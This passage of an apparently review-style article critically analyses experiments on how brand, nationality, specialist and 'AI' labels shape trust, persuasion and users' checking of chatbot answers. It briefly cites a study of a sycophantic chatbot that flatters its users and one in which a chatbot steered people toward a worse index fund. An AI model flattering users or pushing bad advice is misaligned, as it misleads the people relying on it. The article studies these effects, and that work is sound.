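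The grading was also imprecise. Human graders agreed only modestly with one another (an average correlation of 0.30), and GPT-5's scores agreed with theirs to about the same degree. Agreement was better for work made with Claude models (0.48) than for work made with GPT models (0.18). GPT-5 was one of the six models in the study, so it graded some work it had helped to write. On the picture task, scores did not differ significantly even between real tiers, presumably because DALL-E 3 drew all the pictures. That task was therefore very unlikely to reveal an effect of the description.

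The grading criteria did not cover factual accuracy, except that pictures had to match the target. One job application scored a perfect 5.00 after claiming that its fictional author had 95% customer retention and six straight quarters above quota. In most workplaces, someone should question figures like those before the letter goes out. The study does not show whether a flattering description of the model would make people less likely to do so.

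Jahani and colleagues used a method that would help separate a description's effect on prompts from the model's own contribution. They reran prompts written for one image generator, DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3, on the other. About half of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3 came from the better generator, and half from the prompts people had written for it. Those prompts brought no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. A researcher could similarly run the opening requests of oversold and undersold users on one language model. Later messages would be harder to reuse because they respond to particular replies.

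### Choosing between three stars and five

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Michael Klesel and Uwe Messer's study of energy labels, avoids the problem of unequal models because every participant used GPT-4o mini. The 365 British participants chose between two chatbots, both with the invented name "GREGALE", one rated five stars for performance and the other three. They then used their chosen chatbot to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000.

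When participants saw only the stars, about 95% chose the five-star version. Another group also saw energy ratings, from A (very good) to G (very poor). The three-star version had a B and the five-star version had an F. In that group, 68 people chose the three-star version and 105 chose the five-star version.

The 68 were less satisfied afterwards than the five-star group, with a median of 5.33 out of 7 against 6.00. They also rated the chatbot's quality lower, at 5.00 against 5.33. In a random pair with one person from each group, the five-star user would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, counting ties as half. The difference remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Klesel and Messer call it a placebo effect, meaning that people's beliefs about the system changed their experience of it.

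The quality questions are more closely related to checking than most ratings of this kind. Participants rated how far they agreed that the chatbot's responses were "always accurate", "always correct" and "always reliable". People who doubt an answer's accuracy have a reason to look it up, so lower perceived accuracy could plausibly lead to more checking.

But participants chose the star ratings themselves, and those who gave up two stars for a better energy rating probably differed from those who didn't. For example, participants with stronger environmental attitudes responded more to the energy ratings. They may also think less of AI in general, in which case they would have rated any chatbot lower. To reduce this problem, Klesel and Messer analysed only the group that saw energy ratings, but people within that group still chose for themselves. The three-star users also had the "green" model,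 so the energy rating itself could have affected how they rated the chatbot.

A better comparison is between everyone who saw the energy ratings and everyone who did not. The researchers decided at random who saw them, so the result would not depend on what kind of person prefers three stars. Seeing the ratings raised the share of people with the three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%. If having three stars lowers satisfaction, the group that saw the ratings should be slightly less satisfied on average. But a drop of half a point for each person who switched would lower the group's average by only about 0.17 points, which a study of 365 people could easily miss. The comparison would also assume that energy ratings have no other effect on satisfaction, which may be false for someone who knowingly picked the F-rated model.

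Klesel and Messer found no significant difference in how people used the two versions. Three-star users sent a median of 4.5 prompts and five-star users sent 4. The medians for tokens per prompt (tokens are the word fragments that language models process) were about 1,220 and 1,229. Klesel and Messer put the power of these tests, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 5% for the number of prompts and 12% for tokens, but they calculated this after the fact, and such figures are always low when the observed difference is tiny. The group sizes are more informative. With groups of 68 and 105, the tests could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed a small change in behaviour.

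The token count may not measure prompting, because it presumably includes the chatbot's replies. Around 1,200 tokens is roughly 900 words, far more than most people would type to ask about a holiday. The study also did not sort messages by style, so its null result does not contradict the differences that Morabito and colleagues reported.

A holiday plan contains plenty to check, such as hotel prices, flight times and whether a museum opens on Mondays. Klesel and Messer counted prompts and tokens but did not record web searches, so their data would not show the difference between a three-star user who looked up every hotel and a five-star user who looked up none.

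## Does the maker's name or nationality matter?

Morabito and colleagues changed the rank they gave a model but never its maker, so nobody in their study used a Claude model under OpenAI's name. People who choose between ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek are also choosing between companies, and sometimes between countries. Liu and colleagues used the labels "DiscoveryAI" and "ZhengheAI" to isolate the effect of country.

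### One chatbot, two nationalities

In April 2026, researchers recruited a sample of Americans that matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid", on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, which left no neutral answer. Participants then read that the chatbot was a product of either American or Chinese innovation, rated their trust in it, and debated the statement with it for three rounds. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's first answer.

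After the debates, people's reported opinions moved toward the chatbot's side. The average rose from 25.4 to 35.8 (d = 0.59) on a version of the scale where higher scores are closer to that side. Some of that rise may not be persuasion. Everyone started at 0, 20 or 40 on this version, so people who wavered or answered carelessly the second time would also have raised the average, and there was no group without a debate for comparison. This problem affects both labels equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

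The label did not reliably change how far opinions moved. Another model, GPT-5.5, also rated the position expressed in each of the participants' 1,209 messages, without access to the label they had seen. The table shows the Bayes factors for several outcomes. Higher values favour "no difference", and a value of 1 favours neither answer.

| Outcome | Bayes factor for no difference between labels |
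|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's competence, before the debate | 20 |
| Change in the position expressed during the debate | 20 |
| Concessions to the chatbot | 18 |
| Change in reported opinion | 12 |
| Perceived objectivity, after the debate | 9 |
| Counter-arguments against the chatbot | 1.5 |

The label had its clearest effect before the debate began. Participants gave the "Chinese" model lower scores than the "American" model for human-like trust, which covers whether a system seems honest and caring about people's well-being (d = 0.26, p = 0.009). They rated the two models' competence the same, possibly because both descriptions placed the model at the forefront of its country's research. A label with only the words "made in China" might have had a different effect.

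Only 10 of the 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and these were split about evenly between the two labels.

### How much the null result rules out

Liu and colleagues set the limit for their equivalence test on reported opinions at d = 0.28 because that was the smallest effect their study could reliably detect, so smaller effects could still matter. The published test statistics imply that individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of about 18 points, which puts the limit at about five points on the 100-point scale. The average change was 10.4 points, so the test rules out a label effect about half as large as the persuasion effect, but not one a quarter as large.

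The Bayes factors need similar caution. With 403 people, the researchers' approximation cannot give a value much above 20. It also compares "no difference" with a hypothesis that allows for large differences, so it favors "no difference" whenever the true difference is small. For reported opinions, the evidence for "no difference" was weaker on surveillance (a Bayes factor of 3.5) than on social media (14), and suspicion of a Chinese model would presumably matter more when the subject is national security.

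Counter-arguing is the outcome closest to checking, since people usually have to examine a claim before they can dispute it. The study's results on this outcome are its least conclusive. Participants made slightly fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The data therefore do not establish whether there is a real difference.

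The researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the model's name or country. As with Morabito and colleagues' three-question check, this means the results apply only to people who take in the label. The exclusions could also have unbalanced the groups. Judging by the message counts, 181 people remained with the American label and 222 with the Chinese one, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in twenty. If most of the excluded people had seen the American label, that group lost more of its less attentive members.

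The experiment also leaves out much of what a real maker's name conveys. Liu and colleagues invented both companies, so neither name had a reputation. The chatbot was polite throughout, and neither topic involved an obvious conflict between Chinese and American interests, as Taiwan or trade would. Whether social media makes people stupid is mostly a matter of opinion, so participants could not look up a correct answer. The researchers also did not record whether anyone consulted another source.

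### Labels that give people a reason to doubt

A country's name is only a hint that a chatbot might be biased, but DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested a direct accusation in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

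Liu and colleagues suggest that their result differed because Americans feel more hostile towards the other party than towards a distant rival country. That may be right, but the two results may not conflict. A 28% reduction in their experiment would have been about 2.9 points, well inside the five-point limit of their equivalence test, so the test could not have ruled it out.

Even an explicit warning can change what users think of a chatbot more than it changes the chatbot's influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes this pattern with a chatbot that flatters its users.

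In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. The chatbot's influence was no weaker when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice.

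This is better evidence about reliance than a debate over social media, because the advice was sometimes plainly wrong and people could have caught the error by comparing the funds carefully. Knowing who provided the chatbot and what the provider stood to gain did not protect people from the bad advice. But the label named a type of provider rather than a particular bank, so the result may not apply to a bank that customers already admire or dislike.

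By contrast, *The Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), a report of four studies, found that consumers were more likely to adopt content from a domestic AI system than from a foreign one. Origin may therefore matter more when people are deciding whether to use content than when they are already debating with a chatbot.

### Trust in real companies

These experiments avoided real names, but Zou (2026) asked about them in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms. The equivalent figures were 60% for Gemini and 41% for Anthropic's Claude. Zou, who works at Profound, attributes the ChatGPT and Gemini figures to the fame of OpenAI and Google.

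These percentages are less impressive than they look. On average, respondents knew roughly six of the eight platforms. If they had picked three of those six at random, they would have picked each one about half the time. ChatGPT's score among non-users is only slightly above half, and Claude's is below it. Everyone in the survey also used at least one assistant, so the people who did not use ChatGPT had mostly settled on a competitor, which they probably ranked highly.

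Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three, 35 points more than among non-users. Zou concludes that challengers have to earn trust through use, while the reputations of the established companies "roughly match or exceed their users' experience". The second half of that conclusion doesn't fit the figures for ChatGPT, whose users also put it in the top three more often than non-users did, though by a smaller margin of 24 points.

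In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) asked 405 people in China to rate both DeepSeek and ChatGPT on five-point scales. All had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. The researchers separated cognitive trust, a judgement of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which includes feeling understood and being willing to share personal matters. They also measured trust in the government's handling of AI, and compared people one standard deviation below and above the average.

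| Average rating (1–5) | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust, all participants | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Affective trust, all participants | 3.44 | 3.18 |
| Affective trust, low trust in government | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Affective trust, high trust in government | 3.68 | 3.25 |

The gap in affective trust (d = 0.38) was about three times the gap in cognitive trust (d = 0.13). In the American experiment, nationality similarly changed how well-meaning a system seemed but not how capable it seemed. The gap in affective trust was much wider among people with high trust in the government, which suggests that some users extend their opinion of a country's institutions to its AI products.

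According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, the consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and in 11 of those countries a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI. Yet according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, Chinese models had a net trust score (the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who distrust them) of −8, compared with +16 for American models and +22 for Japanese ones. Few people outside Japan are likely to have used a Japanese model, so Japan's higher score probably reflects the country's general reputation.

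### Trust in what?

Much of this trust has little to do with whether answers are correct. Zou introduces the subject by asking which provider will handle sensitive information responsibly. The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). Someone could trust a company to protect their data and still look up every figure its chatbot gives them.

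In a survey by the consultancy Artificial Analysis, 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the European Union were willing to use Chinese models, according to *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025). More than half, however, would do so only if the model ran on infrastructure outside China, which shows how much they care about their data. Moving a model to another country's servers can change who has access to the conversations, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

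Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* quotes a Chinese graduate student who normally used DeepSeek to keep her data away from the American government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more because the Chinese government would not see what she wrote. Neither choice depended on which chatbot was more likely to be right.

### Why surveys cannot separate reputation from quality

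Even in a survey about accuracy alone, respondents would be comparing products with different outputs. Chatbots from different countries gave different accounts of the same world events, according to an article from the USC Center on Public Diplomacy. For instance, the French model Mistral gave NATO and Europe far more prominence than ChatGPT did in discussing the war in Ukraine. A French user who prefers Mistral may be responding to its nationality or to what it wrote.

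Huang and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They measured cognitive trust partly by asking whether the system works "with minimal technical issues". Many people in China reach ChatGPT through a VPN, a service that gets around network restrictions, so a poor connection could lower their rating of it whatever they think of American companies. DeepSeek may also write better Chinese.

Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this. Claude's users may trust it more because it served them well, or they may have chosen it because they already trusted it. People who were disappointed may have stopped using it, and counting them as non-users would make the gap in trust look larger. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot show whether use raises trust or trust leads to use. A trial that gave a random half of a group free access to Claude could show whether use raises trust, but it would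 not separate the effect of the name from that of the product.

Non-users' opinions of an AI system do not measure the effect of its name alone, because someone who has never opened Gemini may have read reviews of it or watched a colleague use it. A good reputation can accurately reflect a system's quality, so trusting a system without having used it is not necessarily a mistake.

### A real name on the same text

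An experiment that attached real names to identical content could separate the two. The closest study is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). Users of the social network X can ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or the AI search service Perplexity whether a post is true. Among those who did so between February and September 2025, Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity's users.

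The researchers then showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans responded differently from Democrats when participants knew that Grok had written a fact-check, but not when they knew that Perplexity had.

Accuracy is unlikely to explain why people divided over Grok but not Perplexity. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's verdicts matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. But comparing the two products doesn't isolate the effect of the name, because their verdicts agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. The better evidence for that effect is that the split over Grok depended on whether its name was disclosed.

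The result also shows how an average can hide a label effect. If Grok's name made Republicans ten points more likely to believe a fact-check and Democrats ten points less likely, the average effect in a sample with equal numbers of each would be zero. Liu and colleagues tested for one split of this kind. They found good evidence that the Chinese label did not matter more to people with a defensive belief in their own nation's greatness. They also adjusted for political orientation, but that does not test whether the label affected the left and the right differently.

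A fact-checking chatbot's name may influence whether people choose it and whether they accept its verdict, but that is different from whether they check the chatbot itself. Cheng (2026) describes a design that comes closer to a full test of origin. It presents the same model as the product of the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source project. The third label provides a comparison that Liu and colleagues lacked.

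None of these researchers showed people the same answer under the names of rival laboratories and recorded who checked it. Such an experiment would need to be large. If 40% of people check an unlabeled answer and a famous name lowers that to 35%, a researcher would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

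## Is a famous chatbot trusted more than a specialist or unnamed tool?

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested how credible people find the same health advice when it is labelled as coming from ChatGPT, a widely known general-purpose chatbot; from a less familiar chatbot that claims to specialise in medical questions; or from a human nurse. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data.

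### ChatGPT against an "AI nurse"

In July 2025, 1,502 American adults read three conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. The questions were whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs to have children later. One randomly assigned group read that all the advice came from "Nurse Dobson", a registered nurse answering through a patient portal. Another read that it came from an "AI nurse", custom-built to simulate a health professional using medical data. The third read that it came from ChatGPT, a general-purpose AI not built for clinical use.

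| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should take the advice (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The first two rows cover only the cholesterol and chest-pain questions. The human nurse scored significantly higher than either AI on all four measures. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than the "AI nurse" on each measure, but none of those differences was significant.

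The p-value for the difference in credibility between the two AIs was 0.68, which makes them look more alike than they were. The researchers used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplied each p-value by three, the number of comparisons, so the uncorrected value was about 0.23. The margins of error are more informative and suggest that the true difference lies between 0.05 points in favour of the "AI nurse" and 0.21 points in favour of ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT's name may therefore have had a modest advantage over the specialist label, and any advantage for the specialist label was tiny at most. By comparison, the human nurse led the "AI nurse" by 0.40 points.

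In PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Landrum said that labeling a tool as specialized "didn't make people trust it more than ChatGPT". That fairly describes the average, but the two labels differed in fame as well as specialization. ChatGPT's familiarity may have helped it about as much as medical training helped the "AI nurse", or neither may have mattered. Participants also read that ChatGPT was not built for clinical use, which people don't usually read just before using it.

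To separate the effect of fame from that of specialization, researchers would need to compare a famous general chatbot, a famous specialist chatbot, an unknown general chatbot and an unknown specialist chatbot. For the famous specialist, they could use the name ChatGPT Health, a product OpenAI has announced.

### Who responds to a specialist label?

The two AI labels did affect some people differently. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Participants who were more skeptical tended to rate the "AI nurse" as more competent than less skeptical participants did (a correlation of 0.18), but skepticism had no significant relation to how competent participants thought ChatGPT was (−0.04).

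The published regression coefficients imply that people one standard deviation more skeptical than average rated the "AI nurse" about 0.17 standard deviations more competent than ChatGPT, while people one standard deviation less skeptical than average rated it about 0.25 standard deviations less competent. The near-tie in the table may therefore average out two opposite preferences, as could happen with Republicans and Democrats who saw Grok's name.

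Landrum and colleagues suggest that skeptics like a source that seems to have medical expertise but doesn't belong to the medical establishment. The analysis was exploratory, so another study would need to confirm the pattern. If the explanation is right, a specialist label would appeal most to people who are reluctant to ask a doctor, which is one of the better ways to check a chatbot's medical advice.

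Specialist tools do not clearly deserve more trust. According to heise online's *Medicine*, physicians gave answers from leading general models average scores of 3.52 to 3.62 on a four-level scale, while the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI scored 3.24 and 3.17. Such results are disputed. The journalist Spichak describes a controversy over a study in which general models beat OpenEvidence on benchmarks, and notes that independent evaluations are lacking. So participants who gave the "AI nurse" no extra credit were not necessarily wrong.

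### Advice that sounds right

Landrum and colleagues also varied the advice. Half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as eating less saturated fat to lower cholesterol. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as keeping full-fat dairy and eating fewer carbohydrates.

The researchers conclude that the content of the advice mattered more than its source. This holds for participants' ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, where intuitive advice scored 0.28 points higher than surprising advice and the human nurse scored about 0.15 points higher than the AIs. For credibility, though, the two effects were about the same size. Intuitive advice scored 0.34 points higher than surprising advice, and the human nurse scored 0.32 points higher than ChatGPT and 0.40 higher than the "AI nurse".

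Surprising advice lost more credibility on the chest-pain question (0.48 points) than on the cholesterol question (0.20 points). Landrum and colleagues think people rely more on intuition when the stakes are higher. But the surprising advice about chest pain was to treat acid reflux, while the intuitive advice was to seek emergency care. Participants could have preferred emergency care because an unnecessary trip to the hospital is a much smaller mistake than an untreated heart attack. On the cholesterol question, neither answer was more cautious than the other, so it probably gives a better estimate of the effect of surprise.

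Participants seem to have compared the advice with what they already believed under all three labels. This is a quick check but an unreliable one, because it counts against advice that is surprising but true and would miss an error that sounds plausible. All the advice in this experiment was accurate, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT's name or a specialist label would make people more likely to accept a mistake.

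### Does an "expert" label make people rely on advice?

Landrum and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without a source, but *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) included one. It is a second analysis of the experiment in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, with the same 285 participants, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

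Each participant rated advice on four financial decisions, such as whether to pay off a credit card or buy a new laptop. One hundred people saw correct source labels, 93 saw wrong ones and 92 saw none. The labels were "AI Financial Assistant", "Certified Financial Planner" and "Online Community Forum". The researchers call "Certified Financial Planner" the expert label, but it names a human profession, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an AI product labeled "expert".

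The table shows how much two of the labels raised ratings compared with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| Rating | "Certified Financial Planner" | "Online Community Forum" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the source | 0.23* | 0.09 |
| Overall quality | 0.25* | 0.17 |
| Trust | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Intended reliance | 0.21* | 0.19* |

The expert label raised intended reliance by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But the forum label raised it by nearly as much, and few people would regard an online forum as more expert than an unidentified source. Perhaps people are slightly more comfortable with advice when they know where it came from. Or the 92 people who saw no labels may have happened to be harsher raters, which would make every label appear to raise reliance. The data can't rule this out because nobody in the main task rated advice both with and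 without a label.

The expert label's effect on trust (0.18) was not significant, but it was too close to the effect on reliance (0.21) to suggest that the label affected the two differently. When Kapadia and colleagues adjusted for participants' other ratings of the advice, including trust, the label's association with intended reliance fell to 0.01. This would make sense if the label led people to think better of the advice, which then made them more willing to follow it. However, participants gave all the ratings at the same time, so the researchers rightly avoid claiming that one led to the other.

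The first paper reported that neither correct nor wrong labels significantly changed intended reliance. It compared whole groups of participants on advice written in an AI's style, and its estimates were 0.23 standard deviations for correct labels and 0.29 for wrong ones. These are at least as large as the effect in the second paper but less precise, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

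The first paper also suggested that an AI label might encourage scrutiny. Participants distinguished more between good and poor writing styles when they thought the advice came from an AI, while the expert label seemed to make them more deferential. This evidence is weak because it comes from a descriptive comparison of small groups. The second paper tested whether the effect of style depended on the label and found no sign of it on any of seven ratings (all p > 0.29).

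The writing style had a clearer effect. Advice in a planner's style scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than advice in an AI's style on a combined measure of readability, reasoning and fit, while the planner's label added 0.19. When participants later ranked all three styles side by side, 47% put the planner's style first, and the figure was almost the same among those who saw no labels. A chatbot can imitate that style without a planner's training, so an unnamed tool may gain some of the benefit of an expert label by sounding like an expert.

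### An "expert AI model" on policy

In 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Some were told that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some were told that a human policy expert wrote it, and some were not told who wrote it.

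The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made little difference. Support rose 0.1 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 2.0. That range rules out a label effect much larger than a fifth of the messages' total effect. Participants also judged the message about equally accurate under each label.

The comparison between the two experts does less to rule out a real difference. Support rose by 1.0 point less when the expert was labeled as AI than when the expert was labeled as human. That gap was not statistically significant, but the margin of error allows for a gap of up to 2.9 points. The gap may be larger among older people, who were less persuaded by the "AI" message than by the "human" one.

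Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that their label combined "expert" with "AI". The first word may have made the message more persuasive and the second less so, with the two effects cancelling out. A group shown only the label "an AI model" would have helped to test this. The researchers also suggest naming specific AI models in future studies, because people may trust some platforms more than AI in general.

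Labels on pictures seem to matter more. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. One likely reason is that a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, while an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. The labels also made people slightly less likely to say they would look for more information. Someone who has dismissed a picture may see no point in checking it, so lower trust does not always lead to more checking.

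### Doctors, patients and the "AI" label

Older medical experiments compared AI with human advisers. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the experiment attributed it half the time to "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and half the time to "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. It described both as having a record "on par with experts in the field".

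Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it seemed to come from the AI. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly. The label also did not significantly affect the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists apparently followed the AI's advice about as often despite rating it lower. This is only weak evidence, because the margins of error would allow the odds of a correct diagnosis to be roughly twice as high under one label as under the other.

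Wrong advice did much more harm than either label. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice. The doctors could check the advice by opening each X-ray in a viewer, zooming in and adjusting the contrast. Gaube and colleagues analysed the final diagnoses, not how the doctors used the viewer, so their results don't show whether anyone examined the images more closely when the advice was labelled as coming from AI.

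*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 members of the public in total. Participants read identical answers to medical questions, attributed to a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had reviewed. In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot's answers as less reliable than the doctor's (d = 0.28), and the gap was almost the same when a doctor had reviewed the chatbot's answers (d = 0.29). In the second, people were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI (d of at least 0.31).

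Reis and colleagues included one small measure of behaviour, which was whether participants saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the chatbot group 18.5% saved it, compared with 19.3% in the doctor group. With 410 people in each group, the real difference could be about five or six percentage points in either direction. Saving a link is also better evidence of curiosity about a service than of willingness to follow its advice.

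The text can matter more than the label in such comparisons. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) describes an experiment that varied both. People trusted information labeled as human slightly more than information labeled as AI (3.80 versus 3.67), but they trusted text actually written by AI more than text written by human professionals (about 3.85 versus 3.62).

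The preference for humans is not universal either. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with nearly 54,000 participants. AI and human communicators had similar effects on perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour, but AI had less effect on people's stated intentions.

### Why a human comparison cannot replace a brand comparison

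Comparing a famous chatbot with a doctor can't separate the effect of the chatbot's name from the effect of the word "AI". If "AI" lowered a credibility rating by 0.4 points and the name added 0.1, the chatbot would rate 0.3 points below the doctor. The gap would be the same if "AI" lowered the rating by 0.3 points and the name had no effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher needs a second AI label, as in the experiment by Landrum and colleagues.

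The reasons people prefer a human may also have little to do with how they choose between machines. A nurse can lose her licence, and patients may expect her to care about them. Reis and colleagues found that people rated identical answers as less empathetic when they thought a chatbot was involved. Neither ChatGPT nor an unknown competitor has a nursing licence, so licensing gives people no reason to check one more closely than the other.

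The table shows which experiments included an unlabeled group and which named a real AI product. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), one of the studies listed, people judged flawed arguments labeled as having human, AI or mixed authorship. The labels influenced even participants who were very familiar with AI.

| Study | Labels | Unlabeled group? | Real AI product named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrum and colleagues | Human nurse, "AI nurse", ChatGPT | No | Yes |
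| Kapadia and colleagues | AI assistant, financial planner, online forum | Yes | No |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Expert AI model, human policy expert | Yes | No |
| *Label Over Logic?* | Human, AI, mixed authors | Yes | No |
| *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | AI disclosure, two stronger warnings | Yes | No |
| Reis and colleagues | Doctor, AI chatbot, both | No | No |
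| Gaube and colleagues | "CHEST-AI", named radiologist | No | No |

None of these experiments has both. None recorded checking either, although other researchers have let readers buy fact-checks of texts with different author labels.

An unlabeled group also differs slightly from a group using an unnamed chatbot. When Gallegos and colleagues gave no author, 39% of participants thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People typing into a chat window usually know that a machine will answer. This may be why there was no detectable difference between a plain AI disclosure and no label in the study of sycophantic AI. For a user of an unnamed chatbot, the closest comparison would be between the same answer labeled "ChatGPT" and labeled "an AI chatbot".

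## Do labels change checking, or only opinions?

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same AI answer under different brand names and recorded who checked it. Morabito and colleagues measured only how closely people copied the model's wording. Several researchers have recorded checking, but they varied something other than the brand, such as the chatbot's tone or whether readers knew who had written a text. Their results show how often people check and whether presenting an answer differently can change that.

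### How often do people check?

The most detailed record comes from Yazan and colleagues, whose browser extension logged the pages that 199 people opened while using a chatbot. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, shown with the chatbot's answers, three of which were right and three wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Some participants saw the right answer (bottlenose dolphins) and others saw a wrong one (Asian elephants). Participants could send the chatbot more messages, click a button for a web search or use any other source.

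| Source | People who never used it | People who did not use it on a given question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 32% | 44–46% |
| Other AI tools, including AI search summaries | 59% | 75–82% |
| Further messages to the same chatbot | 60% | 76–79% |

On any given question, 36–38% of participants opened no page of either kind. Most participants were consistent in whether they opened ordinary web pages. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened them on all six questions and 63 never did, while only 54 checked some answers this way and not others.

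Participants described themselves as more selective than that. When the researchers asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. Some of the 115 may have been selective with other AI tools. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys such as *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), in which 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI responses.

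The rates in the table may not match everyday life. A search button on every page encouraged people to check, and participants knew that the extension was recording them. Most people who started the survey left after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension, so those who stayed may have been unusual. On the other hand, the low stakes may have discouraged checking, since the bonus was only £0.10 per question and a wrong answer, such as confusing dolphins with elephants, would harm nobody.

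### Who checks?

The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether participants opened an ordinary web page (p = 0.92). Participants apparently could tell little from the answers about which ones needed checking.

Checking depended far more on the person. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model, differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the measured factors leave unexplained, and differences between questions account for almost none. The strongest measured predictor was trust in chatbots, based on agreement with four statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable". A rough conversion of the published coefficients suggests that people one standard deviation below average in trust opened an ordinary web page on about 75% of questions, compared with about 37% for people one standard deviation above average. People with more trust were also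 less likely to consult other AI tools but more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a poor check if the chatbot repeats its mistake.

If a famous name raises trust in a chatbot, and people who trust a chatbot more check it less, the name could reduce checking. Human-like trust differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation between Liu and colleagues' two nationality labels. If a famous name raised trust by that much, and the whole association between trust and checking were causal, a checking rate of 40% would fall to about 35%.

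There are good reasons to doubt that the correlation comes entirely from trust affecting checking. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust only after the task, when anyone who had looked up the answers had probably found several mistakes and so had a reason to trust the AI less. Checking may therefore have reduced trust, which would produce the same correlation. Asking about trust before the task would help, but other differences between people would remain. For example, someone who enjoys research might check everything and also have a low opinion of chatbots.

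The trust scale also covered chatbots in general. A long-held attitude to AI could affect a person's habits in a way that a product name on a screen does not.

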